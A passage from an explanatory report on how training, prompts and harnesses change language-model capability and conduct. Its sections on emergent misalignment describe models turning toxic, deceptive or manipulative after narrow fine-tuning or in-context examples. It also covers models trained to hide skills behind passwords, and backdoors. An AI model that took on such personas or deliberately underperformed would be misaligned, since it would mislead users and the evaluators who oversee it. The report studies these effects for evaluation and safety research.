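
Σ p₀(y | x) · ln(p₀(y | x) / p(y | x))

summed over possible replies y and averaged over the new task's questions x. It is zero if nothing has changed. If the original model gave two replies a 50% chance each and training shifts them to 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.51.

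Reinforcement learning can move a model less than fine-tuning because it reinforces correct answers the model already gives. Suppose that on the Lyon question the model answers "28 days" 20% of the time, "twenty-eight days" 5% of the time, and something wrong otherwise. Reinforcement learning rewards both right answers, so ideal training would scale them up in proportion, to 80% and 20%. If the company's written examples always say "twenty-eight days", fine-tuning pushes the model towards the wording it rarely used. Both trained models are always right, but the fine-tuned one has moved further. Shenfeld and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that reinforcement learning ends at the successful solution closest to the starting model. Their proof measures closeness by the divergence with p and p₀ swapped, which predicted forgetting almost as well as the original version.

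They tested the idea thoroughly on a small network that classified handwritten digits as odd or even. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even image, so many different outputs could succeed. The divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in this network, whichever training method they used, and 71% in the language models. Changes in the weights predicted forgetting much less well.

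For the digit task, the team could also work out which correct answers were closest to the original network's, and fine-tuning on those caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. In another test, fine-tuning a model on the outputs of one trained with reinforcement learning gave the same balance of learning and forgetting as reinforcement learning. So the choice of example answers seems to matter more than the training algorithm. Chen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion. In their experiments, fine-tuning on correct answers from the starting model wasn't enough to prevent forgetting, but collecting fresh answers from the current model before each pass through the data reduced it a lot.

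### Challenges to the explanation

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) argue in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* that earlier studies trained too aggressively. When they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on tool use with smaller updates and batches, it scored 1.03 points lower on the new task but 9.27 points higher on older abilities than with more aggressive training. The tool-use test has only 97 questions, so that difference is about one question. In a setting where Chen and colleagues had found severe forgetting, less aggressive fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B matched reinforcement learning on the new task with essentially no loss elsewhere.

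Chen and colleagues had also tried smaller updates, but found that the model then learned less. Joshi and colleagues combined smaller updates with smaller batches, which give the model more updates in each pass through the data. Their result is good evidence that a model can avoid forgetting without learning from its own attempts. It may not contradict the link between forgetting and divergence, since training with smaller updates probably also keeps a model closer to the original.

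Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, challenge that link. Their reinforcement-learned model forgot less than their fine-tuned one even though it diverged more from the original. It also kept about 68% of the attention heads (parts of the attention layers) that the original model used for the task, compared with 52% for the fine-tuned model. But they measured divergence on the old tasks, while Shenfeld and colleagues measured it on the new one. They also used a single 3-billion-weight model and started reinforcement learning from the fine-tuned version, so this is weak evidence against the link.

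The source of the examples matters too. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fine-tuned two models on answers written by Qwen3-32B. Gemma-3-12B lost performance on a much broader range of tasks than Qwen3-14B, whose outputs were presumably closer to Qwen3-32B's to begin with. The fine-tuned Qwen3-14B even scored higher on GPQA Diamond than the models trained with reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning can make a model forget things it learned earlier in the same run. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* that the model's progress changes what it practises. Once it always solves a problem, that problem gives no training signal, and later updates can undo the skill. To isolate the effect, they saved the successful attempts from a reinforcement learning run and fine-tuned fresh copies of the model on them, either in the original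 order or shuffled.

On mathematics, Qwen2.5-3B reached a pass@64 of 51.9% with the original order and 59.4% with the shuffled order. A model's final success rate on each problem was, on average, 7.9 points below its best rate during training in the original order and 3.6 points below when shuffled. Shuffling only works on attempts that have already been made, but mixing old successes into later training also reduced forgetting.

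### Narrow training that changes conduct broadly

Training can also change a model's behaviour on subjects that the examples never mention. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on answers that contained insecure code. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the models learned to write insecure code and also gave toxic and harmful replies to general questions, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, and it didn't appear after training on secure code or on insecure code presented as educational material.

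The educational control suggests that the model learns something about the kind of assistant that would write such code, and not only the code. Later work supports this. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found the same effect after training on wrong answers in other fields, and in reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning. The effect also occurred in models without safety training, so a loss of safety training can't be the whole explanation. Inside the models, the training strengthened features linked to misaligned characters, including one the paper calls a "toxic persona".

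In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for such features in four open models. Misaligned fine-tuning strengthened features for sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened those for safety and for being an assistant. Strengthening a single feature in a normal model made up to 62% of its answers misaligned. The team also searched a million web documents for text that activated these features, and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

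*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that the damage from narrow fine-tuning differed greatly between test questions. The model's activations on a question before fine-tuning partly predicted how it would answer afterwards.

### Can examples in a prompt do the same?

Liu and colleagues found that examples of bad advice in a prompt can make some models give misaligned answers to unrelated questions. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight examples of bad advice about finance or extreme sports, then asked it 64 other questions. When the examples appeared as documents to consult, fewer than 1% of answers were misaligned. When the same advice appeared as an assistant's replies to users, the rate was 30.0 percentage points higher for finance and 31.6 points higher for sports. The gap was about as large on 35 questions unrelated to money, danger, medicine or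 crime.

A further test used the same eight pieces of financial advice in several formats.

| How the prompt presented the bad advice | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Documents | 0% |
| Log of an assistant's earlier answers | 3.9% |
| Log, with a request to continue in the same style | 52.3% |
| Documents, with a request to continue in the same style | 68.0% |

The request to continue had no such effect when the documents contained good advice, so the bad advice was necessary but not sufficient. In Grok 4.1, the gap between examples and documents was only 10.9 points for finance, and several other recent models showed no gap. Emergent misalignment from prompts therefore depends heavily on the model, and it lasts only while the examples are in the prompt.

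### Inoculation prompting

If the framing of bad examples matters this much, a developer can use it to limit what training teaches. In inoculation prompting, the developer trains the model on examples that include an instruction asking for the bad behaviour, then leaves the instruction out when people use the model. *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) describes a setup that puts one of three such instructions, chosen at random for each example, before the user's first message.

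*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that one general instruction, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", almost entirely prevented emergent misalignment from three datasets. The models still learned the narrow behaviour in the data. The method also helped against backdoors, hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off.

This may work because tokens that are already likely have little influence on training under the fine-tuning loss. If the instruction raises the probability of a token in a bad answer from 1% to 80%, training pushes up that token's score only about a fifth as much as it would without the instruction. Context distillation does the reverse by leaving the prompt out during training.

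A separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), found that instructions that bring out the bad behaviour more strongly before training tend to suppress it better afterwards. Developers can therefore compare candidate instructions without a training run for each, but they need to know which bad behaviour the data contains. A user who later writes a similar instruction might also bring the behaviour back.

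### Undoing and inspecting a change

A prompt is the easiest change to undo, because deleting it restores the original behaviour in the next conversation. In the same conversation, the model's earlier replies stay in the context and may keep the behaviour going. A developer can also unload a LoRA adapter, unless someone has merged it into the model's weights without keeping the originals. After full fine-tuning, the only certain way to undo the change is to restore a saved copy of the old weights.

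More training can approximately reverse a change. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* found that a little fine-tuning on harmless data, even data unrelated to alignment, could undo emergent misalignment. Vetter and colleagues got close to the original rates by adjusting single features. But more training can also undo wanted changes. *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025) reports that supervised fine-tuning changes the weights much more than reinforcement learning does, and can overwrite what a model learned from earlier reinforcement learning.

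Tang and colleagues propose having the fine-tuned model answer first, then having the original model read that answer and write the final reply. For the mathematics models, this gave 53.8% on AIME and 69.8% on IFEval, close to the better model's score on each test. The method requires running both models for every request.

Anyone can read a prompt, though its effect may still be surprising. For example, the same eight pieces of advice could produce 0% or 68% misaligned answers depending on one added request. A change to the weights is a long list of numbers, but tools such as sparse autoencoders can reveal part of what it does. The toxic persona feature distinguished misaligned models from normal ones, and sometimes detected misalignment before tests of the model's answers did.

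### Does the harness change safety scores?

Starace's harnesses changed task success by up to 28 points. Gringras tested whether harnesses also affect conduct, using 60,112 scored answers from six models on bias, truthfulness, excessive refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). A ReAct loop and a harness in which a second copy of the model criticised the first answer each lowered the share of safe answers by only 0.8 points on average.

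A third harness, map-reduce, lowered it by 7.3 points. Map-reduce splits a question into parts, has separate model calls answer them, and combines the results. Most of the tests were multiple choice, but the splitting step usually dropped the answer options, so the separate calls answered open-ended questions.

The question format matters a great deal by itself. Gringras gave five models the same questions in both formats.

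| Test | Safe or correct, multiple choice | Safe or correct, open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 79.3% | 85.0% |
| Social bias (BBQ) | 94.3% | 99.2% |

Software extracted the multiple-choice answers and a judge model scored the open-ended ones, so part of each difference may come from the scoring. Within each question format, a harness that sent the whole question to three model calls and combined their answers had almost no effect. On multiple choice, it scored 772 out of 1,100, the same as the models alone. On open-ended questions, it scored 837, compared with 843 for the models alone.

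These results apply to simple harnesses and short questions. The ReAct loop offered only a calculator, a text search of the prompt and a scratchpad, and the models called a tool in 24% of the runs with available logs. In the other runs the harness made a single model call, so those runs were much like runs without a harness. An agent that can send emails or delete files has many more ways to cause harm.

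The averages also hide large differences between models. On the same sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

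## How can anyone tell what a fixed model could do with more effort?

A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know what it could do for people who put more work into it than the testers did. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's test score and the score it could reach with better prompts, tools, harnesses or fine-tuning.

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the bug fixes in SWE-bench Verified using a simple harness. The harness offered a command line, Python and a file editor, and stopped after 50 messages or 2 million tokens. The model solved about 33% of the tasks with this harness, and 62.2% with the best public harness known to use the same model.

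Some of those 29 points may not carry over to other work. The best harnesses are often tailored to the benchmark, with separate prompts for finding the bug, writing tests and retrying. They also tend to use more computing power per task.

The known gap between low-effort and high-effort scores can be small because few people have tried to widen it. Pimpale and colleagues forecast that January 2026 scores on SWE-bench Verified would be 54% with low effort and 87% with high effort, but 55% and 66% on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks. They think the Cybench gap is smaller because far less work has gone into raising scores on that test.

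A test score is a lower bound on what a model can do, as long as luck or memorised answers haven't inflated it. A success shows that the model can do the task under those conditions, but a model that fails one attempt may still be able to do the task.

### When the test stops too early

Effort includes computing power as well as engineering. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests new models for dangerous abilities, and usually has to limit how many tokens an agent can use on each task. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, about 8% of the tasks in its cybersecurity tests were solved only when models could use at least 10 million tokens. One simulated network would take a human expert about 20 hours to attack, and no model completed the attack with a limit below 30 million tokens.

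Long tasks reach the token limit first, so a low limit hides the most impressive successes. AISI estimates each model's time horizon, here the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, this rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task to about 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, so the lower limit also made progress over the past year look slower than it was.

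More tokens don't help on every task. On HealthBench, a medical test, every model levelled off within its usual budget. AISI finds that extra computing power helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. If the score is still rising when the test stops, the model could do better with a larger budget. If the score has levelled off, more tokens probably won't help, though a different harness might.

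*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a simple way to run such tests. Each attempt gets 5 to 30 million tokens, and when the history exceeds 130,000 tokens, the harness replaces the older part with a summary. The agent can submit up to 999 answers, but the run ends early if a separate model judges at least three submissions in a row to be equivalent. If one correct submission out of hundreds counts as success, the result is closer to coverage than to pass@1.

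### Old models in new papers

Published research can understate what AI can do simply because much of it tests old or cheap models. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) used a language model to screen papers published between 2022 and April 2026, and found 18,574 that tested language models on practical work such as medicine, law or programming. They could get readable full text for 4,766 of these. They rated the tested models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score (150 for GPT-5).

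In the median paper, the best model tested was 10.45 points behind the best public model at the time, or about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. This figure is uncertain because only 18.4% of the full-text papers gave a testing date. Where the date was missing, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed it was 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a rated model, the median gap was 3.52 points.

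This gap measures the effect of choosing a different model, not how much better the same model could have done with more effort. The audit found that papers often omit the details needed to judge that. Of the full-text papers on models with a reasoning mode, only 21.2% stated whether it was on. Yet about half of all abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general, even though the evidence might come from one small model with no tools.

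### Compute-equivalent gain

Eight extra points on one benchmark may be harder to get than twenty on another. In 2023, Davidson and colleagues proposed a common unit for comparing such improvements, the compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which training compute would have to increase to produce the same improvement without the technique. If a model trained with compute C reaches a certain score using a technique, and a model without it would need compute C′ to match that score, the gain is C′/C.

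One of their examples is a verifier, a model that rates candidate solutions to mathematics problems so that software can submit the best one. Training the verifier on human ratings of each step, rather than on whether the final answer was right, raised accuracy by about 8 points. A larger model, with about 200 times the training compute, scored 20 points higher without this change. If every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points, 8 points are worth

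200^(8/20) ≈ 8

times the compute. The table shows this and four other estimates.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Computing cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a model to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | over 20 | about 0.1% | unchanged |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | over 9 | none | 10 times higher |
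| Choosing among 100 solutions with a verifier | over 26 | about 0.05% | 200 times higher |
| Training the verifier on ratings of each step | about 8 | about 0.001% | unchanged |
| LATS, a harness that searches through a tree of attempts | over 10 | none | about 80 times higher |

Most of the techniques in the survey improved performance as much as using more than 5 times the training compute would, and some as much as using more than 20 times. Fine-tuning usually took less than 1% of the compute used for the original training. These figures leave out human labour, which can be large. For example, people rated 800,000 steps to train the verifier, which would take more than 1,100 hours at five seconds each.

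The measure is rough because it depends on how much extra training helps on the chosen test. If the larger model had scored only 10 points higher, the same 8-point improvement would have counted as a gain of about 69. Fine-tuning on scientific text had an estimated gain of 1,700 on one mathematics benchmark and 5 on another, GSM8K. The measure has no meaning for tasks that no model can do without tools, such as looking up today's news. Davidson and colleagues also relied on other researchers' published results, which may favour tests where a technique looks good. They suspect that gains from several techniques don't simply multiply.

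Newer estimates are of a similar size. In 2025, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* compared reasoning models with the ordinary models they probably came from. It put the combined gain from reasoning training and longer thinking at a factor of about 10 (range 1 to 100). The two seemed to contribute about equally, so each would be worth a factor of about 3. But Epoch AI had to guess which model each reasoning model came from, and about a tenth of the benchmarks it checked showed essentially no improvement. The gain can also change with the size of the model. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), which applies the measure to training algorithms, separates those that help at every scale from those whose benefit depends on compute.

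### Models trained to hide a skill

Researchers can only measure compute-equivalent gain for techniques that somebody has already tried. To test whether a method would uncover an unnoticed ability, they need a model with a hidden ability that they already know about.

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, fine-tuned models to show certain skills only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the skills without the password. Fine-tuning on a few high-quality demonstrations was often enough to recover a skill completely, and could also bring back other skills, even ones locked with different passwords. Fine-tuning was less reliable without good demonstrations, which may be impossible to get if the model is better at the task than anyone who could write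 them.

In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues trained models to hide abilities, then compared prompting with fine-tuning as ways to recover them. Prompting could recover hidden abilities on multiple-choice questions. For writing code, only fine-tuning worked on the models trained to hide their abilities more robustly.

Fine-tuning on a handful of examples is a useful check on prompting because so few examples can't teach a model much. If 50 examples raise a model's score from 10% to 60%, it probably had most of the skill already. With 50,000 examples, the training itself may have taught the skill. Experiments on this check used artificial models that showed a skill only when given one clear signal, and a model that underperforms for some other reason may not respond as they did. For most closed models, outside evaluators can't run this check unless the developer gives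 them special access.

### What evaluators and regulators do about it

Davidson and colleagues advise evaluators to use the best available techniques when testing for dangerous abilities, and to treat the results as lower bounds. They also recommend a safety buffer, with safeguards introduced before a model reaches the level that would cause concern. They cite Anthropic's 2023 policy, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time and treated the threshold as reached if it passed half of the tasks.

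METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI agents, also measures time horizons. According to Starace, it treats its published figures as reasonable lower bounds and warns that better elicitation can make a very large difference. It spent two to three weeks of engineering time tuning harnesses for two of the models it tested and did less for the others, so some of the measured differences between models could come from this uneven effort.

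AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* calls for rigorous testing at the upper limit of a model's abilities. But for some cybersecurity tests, AISI keeps a simple harness and a limit of 2.5 million tokens, knowing this understates what models can do. The limit makes models easier to compare. Without it, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. AISI now also tests models with several budgets, including very large ones, and is trying to define the smallest budget at which the range of tasks a model can solve stops growing.

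The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models asks developers of the most powerful ones to use state-of-the-art elicitation and to give outside evaluators appropriate access. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a model provider's legal duties, as a rule of thumb, if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute.

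Most fine-tuning that uses less than 1% of the original training compute falls far below that level, and a new prompt or harness uses no training compute. A company could therefore make a model much more capable without legally becoming its provider. Davidson and colleagues warned in 2023 that rules based on large training runs would miss improvements that use little compute.

### Testing the model or the whole system

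Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that an agent's score reflects both the model and its harness. With one standard harness, six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other on SWE-bench Pro. Moving Claude Opus 4.5 from that harness to Claude Code raised its score by 9.5 points.

They want researchers to publish a description of the harness with every score. To compare models, researchers should either use one fixed harness for all of them or test each model with several. The second design takes more test runs, but it can separate the effects of the model, the harness and particular pairings of the two. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a broader 13-item checklist for published evaluations, including the exact model version, the test date, the reasoning setting and the tools. They want journals to enforce it and funders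 to make it a condition of grants.

Zhang and colleagues go further and claim that, on long tasks, the harness often matters at least as much as the choice of model. They limit this claim to models of similar ability, which makes it less surprising, since such models usually have similar scores.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, used 30,859 agent runs from 22 benchmarks to measure how reliably current tests rank complete systems and the models underlying them. A complete system is a particular model in a particular harness. Reliability was scored from 0 to 1, where 1 means that new tests of the same kind would give the same ranking. Rankings of complete systems scored 0.935 to 0.994, while those of the underlying models scored between 0.148 and 0.841, depending on the benchmark.

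Adding more tasks does little to fix this. With unlimited tasks, the reliability of a ranking of models would be

V / (V + W/n)

where V is the variance due to lasting differences between models, W is the variance due to some models suiting some harnesses better than others, and n is the number of harnesses. If V and W are equal, one harness gives a reliability of 0.5 however many tasks there are, while four harnesses give 0.8. In the real data, Hardy and colleagues estimate that unlimited tasks would raise reliability by at most 0.097. Nine of the benchmarks came from one public leaderboard, which had tried only two or three harnesses on each.

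Zhang and colleagues think a score has a clear meaning only as a property of the whole agent, while Hardy and colleagues say its meaning depends on what the evaluator wants to know. The second view seems more useful. The haulage company should test the complete assistant on its own documents, because its drivers will use the complete assistant. A developer deciding whether to release a model's weights needs to consider every system that other people might build with them. Even an average over many harnesses could understate the danger, since someone who wants to misuse the model can choose the harness that works best.
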